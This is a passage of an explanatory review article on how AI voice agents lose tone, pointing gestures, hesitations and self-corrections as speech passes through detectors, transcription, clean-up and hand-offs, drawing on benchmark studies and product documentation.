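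The researchers looked at 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and a smaller Qwen model. The two most common errors were choosing something right next to the finger and ignoring the gesture to describe some other noticeable object. Less often, the model found the right object but answered the question wrongly. In one picture, the wearer points at a white jacket, but the perspective makes the finger appear closer to a brown one, and both models chose wrongly.

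Training on simulated scenes alone raised the smaller Qwen model's score on real scenes from 58% to 72%, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. Its score on simulated scenes rose more, from 58% to 81%, probably because real people point less neatly than a simulated hand.

### Finding the object and answering about it

A model can answer a question correctly even when it has misidentified the object. If a user points at one of two black pots and asks what colour it is, "black" is correct for either pot. But an agent asked to throw one of them away has to identify which one the user means.

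Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Beyond Language*, using a collection of pictures called EgoPoint-Ground. The model receives a picture, the position of the hand and a vague phrase such as "that boy", and has to draw a box around the right object. An answer counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover. In real photographs, the best existing model was right 70% of the time and people 92%. Prompting a model to work out the direction of the finger, list the objects along that line and then check them against the words raised the score to 82%.

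The researchers also tried to measure how much the words and the hand each contribute. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 70% with both, 68% with the phrase alone and 61% with the hand alone. The small drop without the hand may understate how much pointing matters, because the phrase-only test removed only the hand's coordinates. As the researchers define the test, the model still received the same photograph, with the pointing hand in it. People scored 93% under these conditions, presumably because they could see where the finger was pointing. The model scored 57% with neither the phrase nor the coordinates, so the picture alone was often enough to find the answer. A proper test of losing the gesture would have to remove the hand from the picture.

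Users may also point at several things in a row. For *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to wear Ray-Ban smart glasses and film themselves pointing at things. The researchers wrote 672 multiple-choice questions about 300 of the videos, and some of the questions depend on the order of the gestures. In one example, the wearer pointed at two black pots, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-32B both answered that the pots were different colours.

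The researchers then gave a model the three-dimensional positions of 21 points on the hand in each frame, along with the video. The best version scored 68.1%, 5.4 points better than the strongest existing model. They also report a 6.5% improvement over training on the same questions without the hand positions. This supports the idea that part of the difficulty is seeing exactly how the hand is positioned.

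### When the picture comes too late

An agent with a camera also has to match each gesture to the right word. According to *Recognizing Co-Speech Gestures in-the-Wild* (2026), 97.5% of gestures start before the word they go with and 85.7% end after it, so at least 83% last for the whole word. The gestures in that study depict meanings and don't only point. If pointing is timed similarly, a frame captured during the word "this" will usually show the right gesture, but a later frame may not.

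Suppose a shop worker wearing smart glasses looks at two lamps of the same model, one with a crack at the back of its base. The worker tells an agent, "Log this as damaged, that one's fine", while pointing at each lamp in turn.

| Time | Words | Finger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 s | "this" | on the left lamp since 0.1 s |
| 0.6 to 1.3 s | "as damaged" | leaves the left lamp at 1.0 s |
| 1.4 to 1.8 s | "that one's" | on the right lamp since 1.3 s |

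The software sends the model a single frame, captured at 1.6 seconds, one second after the speaker finished saying "this". In that frame, the finger is pointing at the lamp on the right. The transcript is correct, and the model correctly identifies the lamp in the picture, but the agent writes off the undamaged lamp. It has no reason to doubt this from the words or the picture, because the crack isn't visible. A frame from 0.5 seconds would have shown the finger pointing at the lamp on the left, but to use it the software would need to have kept its recent frames and to know when the speaker said each word.

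Sending frames at regular intervals helps only if they are frequent enough to catch the gesture. If the camera captures one frame every T seconds and the finger stays on the object for d seconds, the chance of catching it is d/T, or 100% if d is longer than T. With one frame per second, the software has a 90% chance of catching the finger during its 0.9 seconds on the left lamp, but only a 40% chance of catching a 0.4-second gesture.

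Even with all the frames, a model needs the time each one was captured. *Listening with the Eyes* (2026) tested models on the same frames and transcript, with and without timestamps. Removing the frame timestamps worsened results the most, but removing the word timestamps also worsened them in every task that involved speech. A plain transcript has no word timestamps, so an agent that combines one with a video may detect that the user pointed at both lamps but not which one "this" referred to.

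People track such timing very closely. In one of Clark and Krych's videos, a builder asks "like this?" while holding a block over one spot, then starts to move it to another. A tenth of a second before the block gets there, the director says "yeah that end". The builder moves the block back to the first spot, apparently realising that the "yeah" came too early to be about the second.

People, too, can lose the benefit of a shared view when it is delayed. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004), in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, asked 12 pairs of students to solve puzzles on two computers. One student could move the pieces, and the other knew the solution and gave instructions. Pairs took 52 seconds per puzzle when the instructor's screen showed the pieces moving immediately, 70 seconds when it showed them three seconds late, and 77 seconds when it didn't show them at all. The researchers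 concluded that the delayed view made pairs no faster than having no view, though pairs used fewer words with it.

The immediate view helped most when the pieces kept changing colour, so nobody could rely on descriptions like "the red one". Such a view should likewise matter most to an agent when things are hard to name, such as identical lamps or several files called "final".

A live camera doesn't guarantee a useful view either. Gergle and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an expert helped someone repair a bicycle. Pairs were much faster side by side than when they could only talk. But when the expert saw the bicycle through a camera on the other person's head, the pairs were no faster than with sound alone. The camera slipped, its field of view was poor, and the expert couldn't point at anything in the picture.

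### Pointing on a screen

Software can often find out what a computer user is pointing at without interpreting a picture. If the user has selected a file, the operating system records exactly which one, so perspective and nearby objects can't cause confusion. The main risk is that the selection is out of date. A user may have clicked on the second file a minute ago and now be talking about the fourth.

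The cursor's position is more current but less deliberate. Gergle and colleagues describe how an instructor who sees a partner's cursor hovering over the right piece can just say "that one". This works because both people are watching the cursor. A user working alone with an agent may have left it wherever they last clicked.

Gaze requires no effort from the user, but it is the least precise of the three. Ghaleb and colleagues cite a study of people assembling things together in which pointing combined with speech reliably identified an object, while gaze and head direction showed only roughly where it was. People also look at things they aren't talking about. Clark and Krych's directors looked at the builder's blocks for an average of 2.6 seconds at a time and at their own finished model for 1.9 seconds, so even a perfect eye tracker would often have recorded them looking at the wrong one.

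Software can record when clicks, cursor movements and glances happen, so it can match them to the word "that" more easily than it can match a pointing hand in a video. It can also compare these signals. If the cursor is on the fourth file while the second is still selected, the agent can tell that "delete that one" is ambiguous, even though the transcript looks clear.

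## Do people compensate when tone and gesture do not get through?

An agent doesn't need to hear a user's tone or see a gesture if the user puts the same information into words. People often do this for a listener who is missing something. Levinson, writing about robots that interact with people, notes that humans are excellent at adapting to partners with restricted abilities, such as children, foreigners and people with aphasia. When a barrier hid the blocks, Clark and Krych's pairs avoided most mistakes by talking more. If users did the same with agents, many of the misreadings in the earlier examples would not happen.

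But those directors could see the barrier. A user talking to an agent may not know what the agent is missing.

### Sarcasm by e-mail and by voice

E-mail is a good test because everyone knows that it carries no sound. In one of the five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005), students sent each other sarcastic and serious statements by e-mail or by voice. The senders predicted how often the receivers would recognise which was which.

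Senders expected to be understood about 78% of the time, whether by voice or by e-mail. Receivers who heard a voice were right 73% of the time, while those who read an e-mail were right 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Senders overestimated e-mail much more than voice because they made almost no allowance for the missing sound, and if they didn't notice the loss, they had no reason to compensate for it.

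Kruger and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective. People who type a sarcastic sentence hear the sarcasm in their heads and forget that the reader won't. To test this, the fourth experiment had senders read their messages aloud after typing them, as Petrasch and Jucks (2026) describe in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*. Senders who used the tone they intended were still overconfident, but those who had to use the opposite tone were not, apparently because hearing it showed them that their words could be misread.

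These results are about what senders believed. They don't show how many words people would add if their own files or money were at stake.

Replications of the e-mail experiments are hard to find. FORRT's *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* list, part of an atlas of replication attempts, covers 137 studies from the journal but records no attempt to replicate this work. Related experiments have had similar results, though. In one that Petrasch and Jucks describe, speakers recorded an ambiguous phrase with one of four meanings in mind and overestimated how often listeners would identify the intended meaning, even when the listeners didn't share their language.

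Familiarity may not help either. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) propose in *The closeness-communication bias* that closeness can lead people to overestimate how well they communicate with friends. Someone who has used the same agent every day for a year might also overestimate how well they communicate with it, but this is speculation.

### What people expect a voice chatbot to notice

Petrasch and Jucks asked whether people also expect too much of a chatbot. They showed 327 students in German-speaking countries six short scenes with ChatGPT's voice function. In one scene, the chatbot tells a student that the cafeteria will be open for another 30 minutes. She goes there and finds a queue for food in one version and a locked door in the other. In both, she replies, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria," and the recording uses the same neutral tone.

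When events suggested sarcasm, participants took the remark as sarcastic 82% of the time. They said the chatbot would take it as sarcastic 36% of the time, compared with 1% when events suggested sincerity. In the cafeteria scene, the chatbot could not have known that the door was locked, and Hannah's tone gave it no clue. Some participants assumed that the chatbot knew what they knew.

Many participants did not make the mistake that Petrasch and Jucks emphasise. In the sarcastic versions, 38% of answers were that the chatbot would not notice the sarcasm, and 26% were "maybe". When participants had to choose the chatbot's next reply, 82% of their choices took the speaker literally, for example by wishing Hannah a good meal. Participants' experience with voice chatbots made no significant difference, though only 14% had much of it.

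The participants only watched these scenes, and people speaking for themselves may be more overconfident. In an earlier experiment that Petrasch and Jucks cite, speakers overestimated how well listeners understood their ambiguous sentences, but people who overheard the sentences and knew the intended meaning did not. If this also applies to chatbots, the 36% may be too low for real users.

### Asking a robot for a glass of water

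People might still adapt once the agent starts getting things wrong. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) found that people tend to give robots indirect instructions, especially in situations with established social conventions. Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018), in *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, looked more closely at what happens when the robot can't understand these requests. The two papers share some data, so they are not independent evidence.

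In the 2018 experiment, 49 people each gave three orders to a small wheeled robot controlled by a hidden operator. Some ordered food from the robot, which acted as a waiter, and others asked it to knock down towers of cans. The robot carried out indirect requests for about half of the participants and took such requests literally for the rest. When someone in the second group said "I need a salad", it thanked them for sharing that interesting fact and asked for their order.

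Of the 295 instructions, 52% were indirect. On average, indirect instructions made up 75% of a participant's instructions in the restaurant but only 16% in the tower task. The median was 40% for people who had the literal robot, compared with 100% for those whose robot understood indirect requests. These medians mix the two tasks, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that people adapted.

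Adapting could take many attempts. One restaurant customer tried more than ten ways of asking for water, including "I'll take one water" and "May you please bring me one water?" Finally, "My order is water" worked, and the customer ordered cake and noodles the same way. Williams and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer indirect requests even if the robot kept failing to understand them, but concluded that their results didn't support this, because people stuck with whatever worked. They suggested that participants might never have tried indirect requests if they had known from the start that only direct commands would work.

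The robot's silly replies at least made it obvious that something was wrong, but they didn't explain what to say instead, which is why the customer needed so many attempts. A voice agent that mistakes a question for an order may delete the file without warning.

This experiment examines how people adapt to a limited listener, not to the loss of tone of voice. A modern language model should recognize "Could you bring me a salad?" as a request from the words alone. Being more direct also wouldn't solve every problem, since "Delete that one" is direct but still depends on pointing.

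### Speaking to a person and speaking to a machine

How much people put into words also depends on who they think is listening. In *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, Bennett, Williams and colleagues had 33 people arrange a miniature room, then explain to a human and to a humanoid robot how to make a full-size room match it. A person always controlled the robot remotely, but the researchers told about half of the participants that it was autonomous and told the others the truth.

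| What participants believed about the robot | Words to the human | Words to the robot | Made an indirect request to the human | Made an indirect request to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was autonomous | 87 | 73 | 71% | 29% |
| A person was controlling it | 102 | 205 | 50% | 56% |

People used by far the most words when they believed a person was listening through a machine. They seem to have been compensating, perhaps because they could imagine how hard it would be to follow instructions that way. They were, if anything, briefer with the supposedly autonomous robot than with a human. But word counts varied a lot between participants, so a few talkative people may account for much of the difference.

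The results for indirect requests are weaker. The pattern in the table narrowly missed statistical significance, and Bennett and colleagues found no difference in the share of instructions people phrased indirectly. But if users treat an AI agent like the autonomous robot, they may shorten their instructions without adding the details they would otherwise convey by tone or pointing. The experiment didn't measure whether the longer instructions were clearer.

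### What punctuation and emoji can replace

People who type can replace some of what their voice would convey. A question mark makes "You want to delete that one?" a question. Capitals can show stress, as in "Only send PRIYA the summary". A comma in "Delete the old logs, and backups" suggests that "old" doesn't apply to the backups. Dots after "okay" can show doubt, and emoji or emoticons such as ;-) can replace a facial expression.

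Writers do use substitutes for tone and gesture when they try to be clear. When Thompson and Filik asked people to make their intentions clear in text messages, participants used emoticons more often when they meant to be sarcastic. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* quotes the researchers' conclusion that an emoticon can convey the intention more quickly than extra words.

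Holtgraves and Robinson (2020), in *Emoji can facilitate recognition of conveyed indirect meaning*, tested how much emoji help readers recognize indirect meaning. In one example, Nick asks what Paul thought of his presentation, and Paul replies, "It's hard to give a good presentation." Some participants saw only this text, some saw it with a grimacing face emoji, and some saw only the emoji. They then decided whether "I didn't like your presentation" was a reasonable interpretation of the reply.

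Across two experiments with 125 students, participants accepted the intended meaning 88% of the time with text alone, 91% with text and an emoji, and 92% with an emoji alone. The improvement is small, but acceptance was already high with text alone. Emoji made no significant difference when the reply was an excuse for refusing a request. Holtgraves and Robinson think this is because people conventionally refuse with such excuses, so readers already understand them. Emoji seem most useful when the meaning of the words is uncertain.

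The negative interpretation was correct in every reply that counted towards these scores, so the experiments can't show how often a grimace makes readers see criticism in an innocent message. Filik, Turcan and colleagues (2015) tested both sincere and sarcastic messages in *Sarcasm and emoticons*. A wink helped people recognise sarcasm in ambiguous messages, but emoticons also made people more likely to read sincere messages as sarcastic. Holtgraves and Robinson cite a study in which people who saw the same emoji disagreed 25% of the time about whether it was positive, neutral or negative.

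People also use emoticons less in task-oriented exchanges than in social and emotional ones, according to a study cited in *An Integrated Review of Emoticons in Computer-Mediated Communication*. *Content Analysis of Emoji and Emoticon Use in Clinical Texting Systems* found that 61% of emoji and emoticons in hospital messages expressed the sender's feelings or attitude, while 8% were aimed at the recipient's, often to soften a request. An agent is therefore more likely to learn from emoji how the user feels than which file the user wants deleted.

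Someone who speaks to an agent can't easily add any of this. A speaker who has asked a question by raising their pitch sees no need to add "that was a question". The speech recogniser adds the punctuation, and in a live conversation the speaker may never see it. Users who dictate into a text box, as they can in Claude Code, can correct the text before they send it. But if Kruger and colleagues are right about the mechanism, a user who rereads "You want to delete that one" will hear the question in their head and may not notice that the question mark is missing.

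### When people are likely to compensate

People can compensate only if they know what the listener is missing. They also have to notice that their words are ambiguous. In Snedeker and Trueswell's study, speakers often gave no helpful cues when they could see only one possible meaning. An agent could help by telling the user at the start that it can't hear tone or see the screen.

Feedback can teach people that their messages don't always come across as they expected. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Missed Signals* (2006) describes a manager named Kenny who e-mailed his staff that he would "really like" them to attend an event. They took this as an order, and he says he now has to choose his words carefully. *Lifting the curse of knowing* describes a study in which people judged how someone who didn't know the background would interpret a sarcastic voicemail. It reports that feedback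 improved their ability to take the other person's perspective.

Feedback from an agent is often less helpful. If the agent takes a sarcastic "sign me up" literally, the customer may not find out until the next bill arrives. Even then, the customer may assume the agent misheard the words, and next time speak more clearly but just as sarcastically.

Compensating also takes time, as it did for Clark and Krych's pairs when they couldn't both see the blocks. Someone typing an instruction can stop and rewrite it, but someone who is driving, or trying to stop an agent mid-task, may have time for only a few words.

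A fluent voice interface could make people less aware of the problem. An agent that speaks with natural intonation and well-timed pauses seems able to hear them too, even if it works from a transcript. None of these experiments varied how natural the agent sounded, so they didn't test this. But people can overestimate even an obviously limited machine. The participants whose robot took every indirect request literally still gave it a median score of 8 out of 10 for understanding what they said.

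## Where in an agent pipeline do these cues disappear?

Several programs may handle a user's speech before one of them acts, and each can lose different cues, which makes it harder for users to know what they could compensate for. Suppose an agent has just told its user that the dentist is on Tuesday and physiotherapy is on Thursday, and that the physiotherapist is asking whether the user is still coming. The user wants to cancel the physiotherapy but names the wrong day, saying, "Um, cancel Tuesday... no, the OTHER one?" The stress on "other" marks the correction. The "um" and the rising pitch at the end show that the user isn't sure which appointment is on which day and would like the agent to check.

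The table follows this sentence through an imaginary pipeline that has all the usual steps. Many products skip some of them.

| Step | Text afterwards | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the end of the turn | (still audio) | nothing, if the detector waits through the pause |
| Recognising the words | um cancel tuesday no the other one | the pause, the stress and the rise |
| Adding punctuation | Um, cancel Tuesday. No, the other one. | any hint that this might be a question |
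| Removing hesitations | Cancel Tuesday. No, the other one. | the "um" |
| Cleaning up the text | Cancel the other one. | "Tuesday" |
| Writing the prompt | Cancel the other one. | any sign that software wrote the sentence |
| Handing over to another agent | Cancel the dentist on Tuesday. | the ambiguity |

The agent is now about to cancel the appointment that the user wanted to keep. The worst step is the clean-up, which removes "Tuesday" because the speaker took it back, even though "the other one" meant the appointment that wasn't on Tuesday. Without that word, the next model starts from the last appointment mentioned, the physiotherapy, and concludes that "the other one" is the dentist. A careful model might ask the user, and it would have more reason to if the text still contained the "um" and a question mark.

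### Quiet words and early endings

Many pipelines begin with a voice activity detector, a small model that decides whether a stretch of audio contains speech. If the software discards whatever the detector takes for silence, any quiet words the detector misses never reach the recogniser. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed dictation to eleven recognition systems and measured their word error rates (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text). On 16 whispered messages, running the Whisper recogniser behind such a detector raised Whisper's error rate from 10% to 51%.

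Whispering is an extreme case, but people who are unsure often trail off, and the words they mutter may be the correction. Mansoor and colleagues point out that a missing ending leaves no visible gap in the text. This loss can be easy to prevent. When they made the detector less strict in front of another recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, the share of whispered words lost fell from 32% to 6%, without increasing errors on ordinary speech.

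The software also has to decide when the user has finished speaking. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed length of silence, but no length works well. In *TurnBench*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) annotated 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors. The median pause within one person's turn lasted 0.51 seconds. When the other person waited for the turn to end before speaking, the median gap was 0.38 seconds, so silences in the middle of a turn tended to be longer than those at the end.

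They then tested how many turn ends each of 14 systems detected within three seconds, and how often each mistook a mid-turn pause for the end. The table shows four of the systems. VAP is a research model that predicts who will be speaking next.

| System | Turn ends detected | Mid-turn pauses mistaken for ends | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 s |
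| OpenAI Realtime, semantic mode | 30.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 s |
| VAP | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 s |

With the silence-only detector, "Um, cancel Tuesday" has about an even chance of reaching the agent as a finished instruction. An instruction with two such pauses would get through whole 23% of the time (0.475²), if the detector's mistakes are independent. OpenAI's semantic mode waits longer when the words suggest that the speaker hasn't finished, but "cancel Tuesday" is a complete sentence, so the words alone are unlikely to trigger a longer wait. The speaker's intonation before the pause might show that more is coming. These figures come from conversations between people, who may pause differently when instructing an agent.

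Other developers have run into the same trade-off. *Voice-Light* (2026) set three targets: at most 5% false cut-offs, at least 70% of turn ends detected, and 95% of decisions made within 0.8 seconds. None of the detectors it compared met all three.

### Corrections that arrive too late

Ending a speaker's turn too early does little harm if the agent can still take a later correction into account. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 recordings of people making requests with natural hesitations and changes of mind. An agent succeeded only if it called exactly the right tools with the right details. When speakers corrected themselves, a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o succeeded 17.6% of the time, and GPT-Realtime, which takes audio directly, succeeded 58.8% of the time. All six systems' scores in this category are multiples of one seventeenth, so these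 two probably represent 3 and 10 successes out of 17, a sample too small for a precise comparison.

In one recording, the speaker asks about flights to Rome on 1 June and then changes the request to Milan on 3 June. The cascade searched for Rome because Whisper had finalised the text before the correction came. Gemini Live 3.1 takes audio directly but made the same mistake, because it called the search tool 2.27 seconds before the speaker had finished. GPT-Realtime waited and got the city and date right.

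Searching for the wrong flight is harmless, but cancelling the wrong one may not be. *RASSG* (2026) uses the term "stale execution" for an action that becomes irreversible with a detail the speaker has already corrected, such as a booking that goes through for 3 pm after the speaker has changed the time to 4 pm. The agent may also make the 4 pm booking, so a test that only checks for the correct booking would miss the error.

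OpenAI tells developers that an agent can start looking things up while the user is still talking, but that they should apply their usual permission and confirmation checks before it does anything consequential. It also warns that interrupting the spoken conversation doesn't stop background work. A user who shouts "no, wait!" may therefore silence the agent without stopping a cancellation already under way, unless the developer has written code to stop it.

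### From sound to words

Recognition removes more of the voice than any other step. It turns the example into "um cancel tuesday no the other one", which has a word error rate of zero. Mansoor and colleagues measured rates between 4% and 14% on English messages that one speaker read in a quiet room. Like most researchers, they ignore capitals and punctuation when they calculate this rate, so it can't show whether the transcript kept the stress or the question.

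A recogniser could keep some of this information. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe model can return the start and end time of every word, which would reveal the pause after "Tuesday", though Google warns that requesting these times may make the transcript less accurate. *Non-verbal information in spontaneous speech* (2024) describes a version of Whisper retrained to simultaneously detect emphasis, phrase boundaries and the intonation of a request for a response. A recogniser trained this way could mark "other" as stressed and the ending as a question.

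### What a question mark in a transcript is

A question mark or full stop in a transcript is the software's guess about whether the speaker was asking something. Some recognisers, including Whisper, write punctuation along with the words, so the sound can influence the guess. Other systems use a separate model that adds punctuation to the finished text. Such a model can recognise "Which one is on Tuesday" as a question from its wording, but "the other one" has no verb or question word, so the text gives the model almost no evidence either way.

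Self-corrections make this harder. In *Mark My Words*, Pulipaka, Jain and colleagues (2025) note that models often struggle to punctuate spontaneous speech with false starts and backtracking. *A Proactive EMR Assistant for Doctor-Patient Dialogue* (2026) warns that missing punctuation in a medical transcript affects which words a negation applies to and which actions the software triggers. In the example, "No, the other one" corrects the day, but "Cancel Tuesday? No. The other one" could be someone thinking aloud.

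*Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR for Punctuation Prediction and Topic Modeling* (2023) tested Whisper on recorded life stories in Portuguese and found an F1 of 68% for question marks, with precision and recall both between 64% and 72%. Whisper therefore missed roughly three in ten question marks, and about the same share of those it wrote were wrong. Newer recognisers are probably better. Mansoor and colleagues found that error rates on English speech in quiet conditions rose to between 9% and 23% when punctuation and capitalisation mistakes were counted, but they don't say how many of the errors involved question marks.

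The model that reads the transcript cannot tell that the punctuation is a guess. The transcript arrives where a typed message would, and someone who types "No, the other one." has chosen the full stop. The recogniser prints the same full stop whether it assigned it a probability of 51% or 99%. Developers could pass on the probability, or leave out the punctuation and tell the model so, but the second option would also lose the question marks that the recogniser got right.

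### Removing hesitations and cleaning up

Software that removes hesitations treats them as noise, which makes sense for an e-mail. By default, Google's transcription model keeps repetitions, false starts and words like "um". Its "smart" mode removes them and resolves corrections. In one of Google's examples, a speaker suggests Tuesday for a meeting and then switches to "Wednesday at two", and the transcript mentions only "Wednesday at 2:00 PM". "PM" is a reasonable inference, but whoever reads the transcript can't tell that the speaker never said it. Smart mode also can't be combined with word timestamps, so a developer who chooses it loses the pauses too.

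Some products clean up dictation by default. For example, according to *Gemini for macOS adds new natural language capabilities* (Friedman and Zhou, 2026), the app's dictation removes "ums" and "ahs" and handles corrections. Engadget's *Are you really going to talk to Gemini like that?* describes Rambler, a feature of Google's phone keyboard that goes further and writes down the gist of what someone said. If a user dictates into an agent's text box with these tools, the agent receives only the cleaned-up text.

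The usual ways of scoring transcripts reward this tidying. Mansoor and colleagues compared each transcript with both the script the speaker was reading from and what the speaker said. On quiet English, smart mode lowered Gemini's error rate against the script from 6.9% to 3.9%. It raised the error rate against the spoken words from 3.7% to 4.6%, though that difference could be due to chance. The scripts were written messages, so any "um" the speaker added counted as an error against the script, and a system could improve that score by deleting it.

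*AgenticASR* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 917 utterances that scores whether a system preserves the content, formats numbers and dates properly, removes empty fillers and resolves corrections. None of these criteria checks whether a reader can still tell that the speaker was unsure. A high score also wouldn't show that "the other one" still makes sense after a correction removes "Tuesday", unless the test included such a case.

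Until recently, clean-up usually needed a second model to rewrite the transcript. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser that can produce either raw or polished text in a single pass. Its polished text scored 3.44 for faithfulness on the developers' five-point scale, close to the 3.47 for a two-step process. The single pass is faster, and because the model has access to the audio while it writes, it could in principle use the speaker's tone to decide what to keep.

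A language model seems much less likely to introduce errors when correcting a transcript if it also has the audio. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to check its own transcripts. With only the text, it introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the entirely correct transcripts, depending on the collection, compared with 1% to 3% when it also had the audio. In one medical recording, the text-only version changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing".

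Some of these errors were only spelling differences, and the two versions had different prompts, although the text-only prompt was stricter, with an instruction to leave anything uncertain unchanged. A second model, Voxtral, rarely edited anything and didn't show the same pattern. When Gemini instead corrected the output of a separate recogniser, it damaged 4% to 18% of the correct transcripts without audio and 3% to 7% with it.

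### What the text model and the next agent receive

The text model receives the transcript in a prompt, along with the developer's instructions and usually the earlier conversation. For an agent that works behind a voice model, OpenAI suggests that developers use these instructions to tell the agent that transcripts "can contain mistakes, unfinished phrases, and later corrections" and that it should ask about unclear details instead of guessing. That should help with "Um, cancel Tuesday. No, the other one," but it can't help much with "Cancel the other one," which contains no visible correction. The suggested wording also doesn't mention tone of voice or punctuation.

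Cues can also disappear when one agent passes the task to another. OpenAI's GPT-Live is a voice model that talks to the user and delegates harder work to a separate backend model. Developers can let GPT-Live supply the backend with the conversation, or they can do it themselves. If they do it themselves, GPT-Live's request for help contains an identifier and a time but no description of the task, so the developer's software has to work out what the user wants from the transcript. OpenAI's documentation describes start and end times for pieces of the transcript, which could let a developer recover some of the pauses, but it doesn't describe any field for pitch, stress or tone.

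The software can also send GPT-Live a short summary of the user's screen, including what they have selected. This can replace some of the missing pointing gestures. The summary's designer decides which selections to include.

A summary of the conversation loses more than a transcript, because the model that writes it has to choose one interpretation. The summary "Cancel the dentist on Tuesday" is wrong, even though it is clearer than anything the user said. The agent then calls a tool such as the calendar's cancel function, which requires an appointment and usually has no field for recording uncertainty. Developers could add one, or attach the verbatim transcript to every summary. OpenAI recommends checking whether delegation preserves the user's intent, but gives no error rate for this step.

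### How current products are built

In 2026, OpenAI offers developers three designs.

| Design | Example | What ends the user's turn | What the model choosing the action receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | OpenAI's chained pipeline | a detector or a button | a transcript |
| Native audio | OpenAI's Realtime API | a detector | audio |
| Voice front end | GPT-Live with a backend | no separate detector | text, and images if the developer sends them |

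OpenAI's Realtime API currently uses a native-audio model called gpt-realtime-2.1. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google says that its similar model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, notices frustration or confusion in users and responds differently to them. These models avoid most, but not all, of the steps in the first table. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that OpenAI's earlier speech-to-speech models still needed a turn detector to trigger their replies, so a pause could cut off a user's correction.

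GPT-Live has no such detector in its audio path, because it listens and speaks at the same time. It runs ChatGPT's voice mode, which can now control a user's computer and coordinate other agents. The voice model receives the rising pitch at the end of "the other one?" and could ask "Thursday's?" before it delegates anything. If it delegates straight away, what OpenAI calls "a backend text model", such as GPT-6 Astra, has to choose which one the user meant, and the product works as a cascade for that task.

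Even here, the conversation becomes text for other purposes. Uberti and Malkani say that ChatGPT's interface and parts of its analytics and safety systems still require separate messages, so a server uses partial transcripts and timing to divide the speech into turns. The server keeps a provisional version that can change as more speech arrives, and a final version for the record. Similarly, an agent could act on the provisional version of an instruction only when the action is easy to undo.

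### Why engineers keep the transcript

Transcripts let developers intervene partway through the pipeline. OpenAI recommends the chained pipeline to developers who want to store what the user said, run policy checks before the agent responds, or hold back speech until the system has approved an answer. Developers can also replace the speech recogniser without changing the rest of the pipeline. Similarly, a voice front end lets a company keep the text agent it has already built and tested.

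Text also makes some errors easier to trace. Soniox, which sells speech recognition and so has a commercial interest in cascades, argues that a developer who reads the transcript can see whether an agent misheard, reasoned badly or misspoke. This works well for mishearing but badly for the kind of error in the example, because the log would show "Cancel the other one." followed by a plausible cancellation, and nobody would have a reason to check the recording.

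Soniox's other argument, that tools are harder to use with speech-to-speech models, is weaker than it was a few years ago. In Lin and colleagues' test, GPT-Realtime completed 60% of the tool tasks, while the cascade, which used GPT-4o from the same model family, completed 45%. But GPT-4o is now old, and a cascade or voice front end can use whichever text model is best at the task.

Audio takes more computation than text, partly because there is more input to process. At the average speed in *TurnBench*, 205 words a minute, a ten-second instruction is about 34 words of text, but an audio model has to process the full ten seconds, including silences. A text model runs only when it has a message to answer, while Uberti and Malkani describe voice sessions that stay open and send audio continuously, with a context that keeps growing until the system has to compress it.

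The argument from noise is less clear. If the recogniser gets the words right, the noise doesn't affect the text model, and developers can choose a recogniser that suits their users' surroundings. But with a distant microphone and several people talking in the background, the systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested had error rates from 39% to 95%, which no text model could make up for.

Transcripts also protect privacy. He, Qi and colleagues warn in *Cascaded to End-to-End* that models with direct access to audio bring new risks, and that some major benchmarks reward them for identifying a speaker's gender, age and emotion. A transcript leaves out most of this information. If the agent needs to know that a sentence ended with rising pitch, a developer could add a note to the transcript, and the note would reveal far less about the speaker than the recording does.

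## Do models that take audio directly use the voice?

A speech LLM receives the rise in pitch that turns "You want to delete that one" into a question, but the rise may not affect its answer. The model might identify the words and then respond as it would to a transcript, in which case it behaves like a cascade but costs more to run.

Accuracy scores alone can't show whether a speech LLM uses the voice. The model could beat a cascade because it does, or because it contains a better language model. It could also match a cascade's score while getting different examples right.

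### Comparing a model with its own cascade

Billa dealt with both problems by building cascades around the language models that speech LLMs contain. Ultravox, for example, is built on Llama-3.1-8B, so Billa gave that model transcripts from Whisper and compared its answers with Ultravox's, example by example. If the two systems give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, Ultravox is probably using only the information that a transcript would contain.

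Billa predicts this result for text-sufficient tasks, where the audio adds almost nothing to the transcript, and calls the prediction the cascade equivalence hypothesis. The hypothesis could still be false, because two systems can have the same information and use it differently.

Two systems will sometimes agree by luck, so Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this. If p is the share of examples on which the systems agree and c is the share expected by chance, then

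κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa is 0 when the systems agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. When sorting news stories into four topics, Ultravox and its cascade had a kappa of 0.93. If each system used the four topics equally often, chance agreement would be 25%, so this kappa would mean they agreed on about 95% of the stories.

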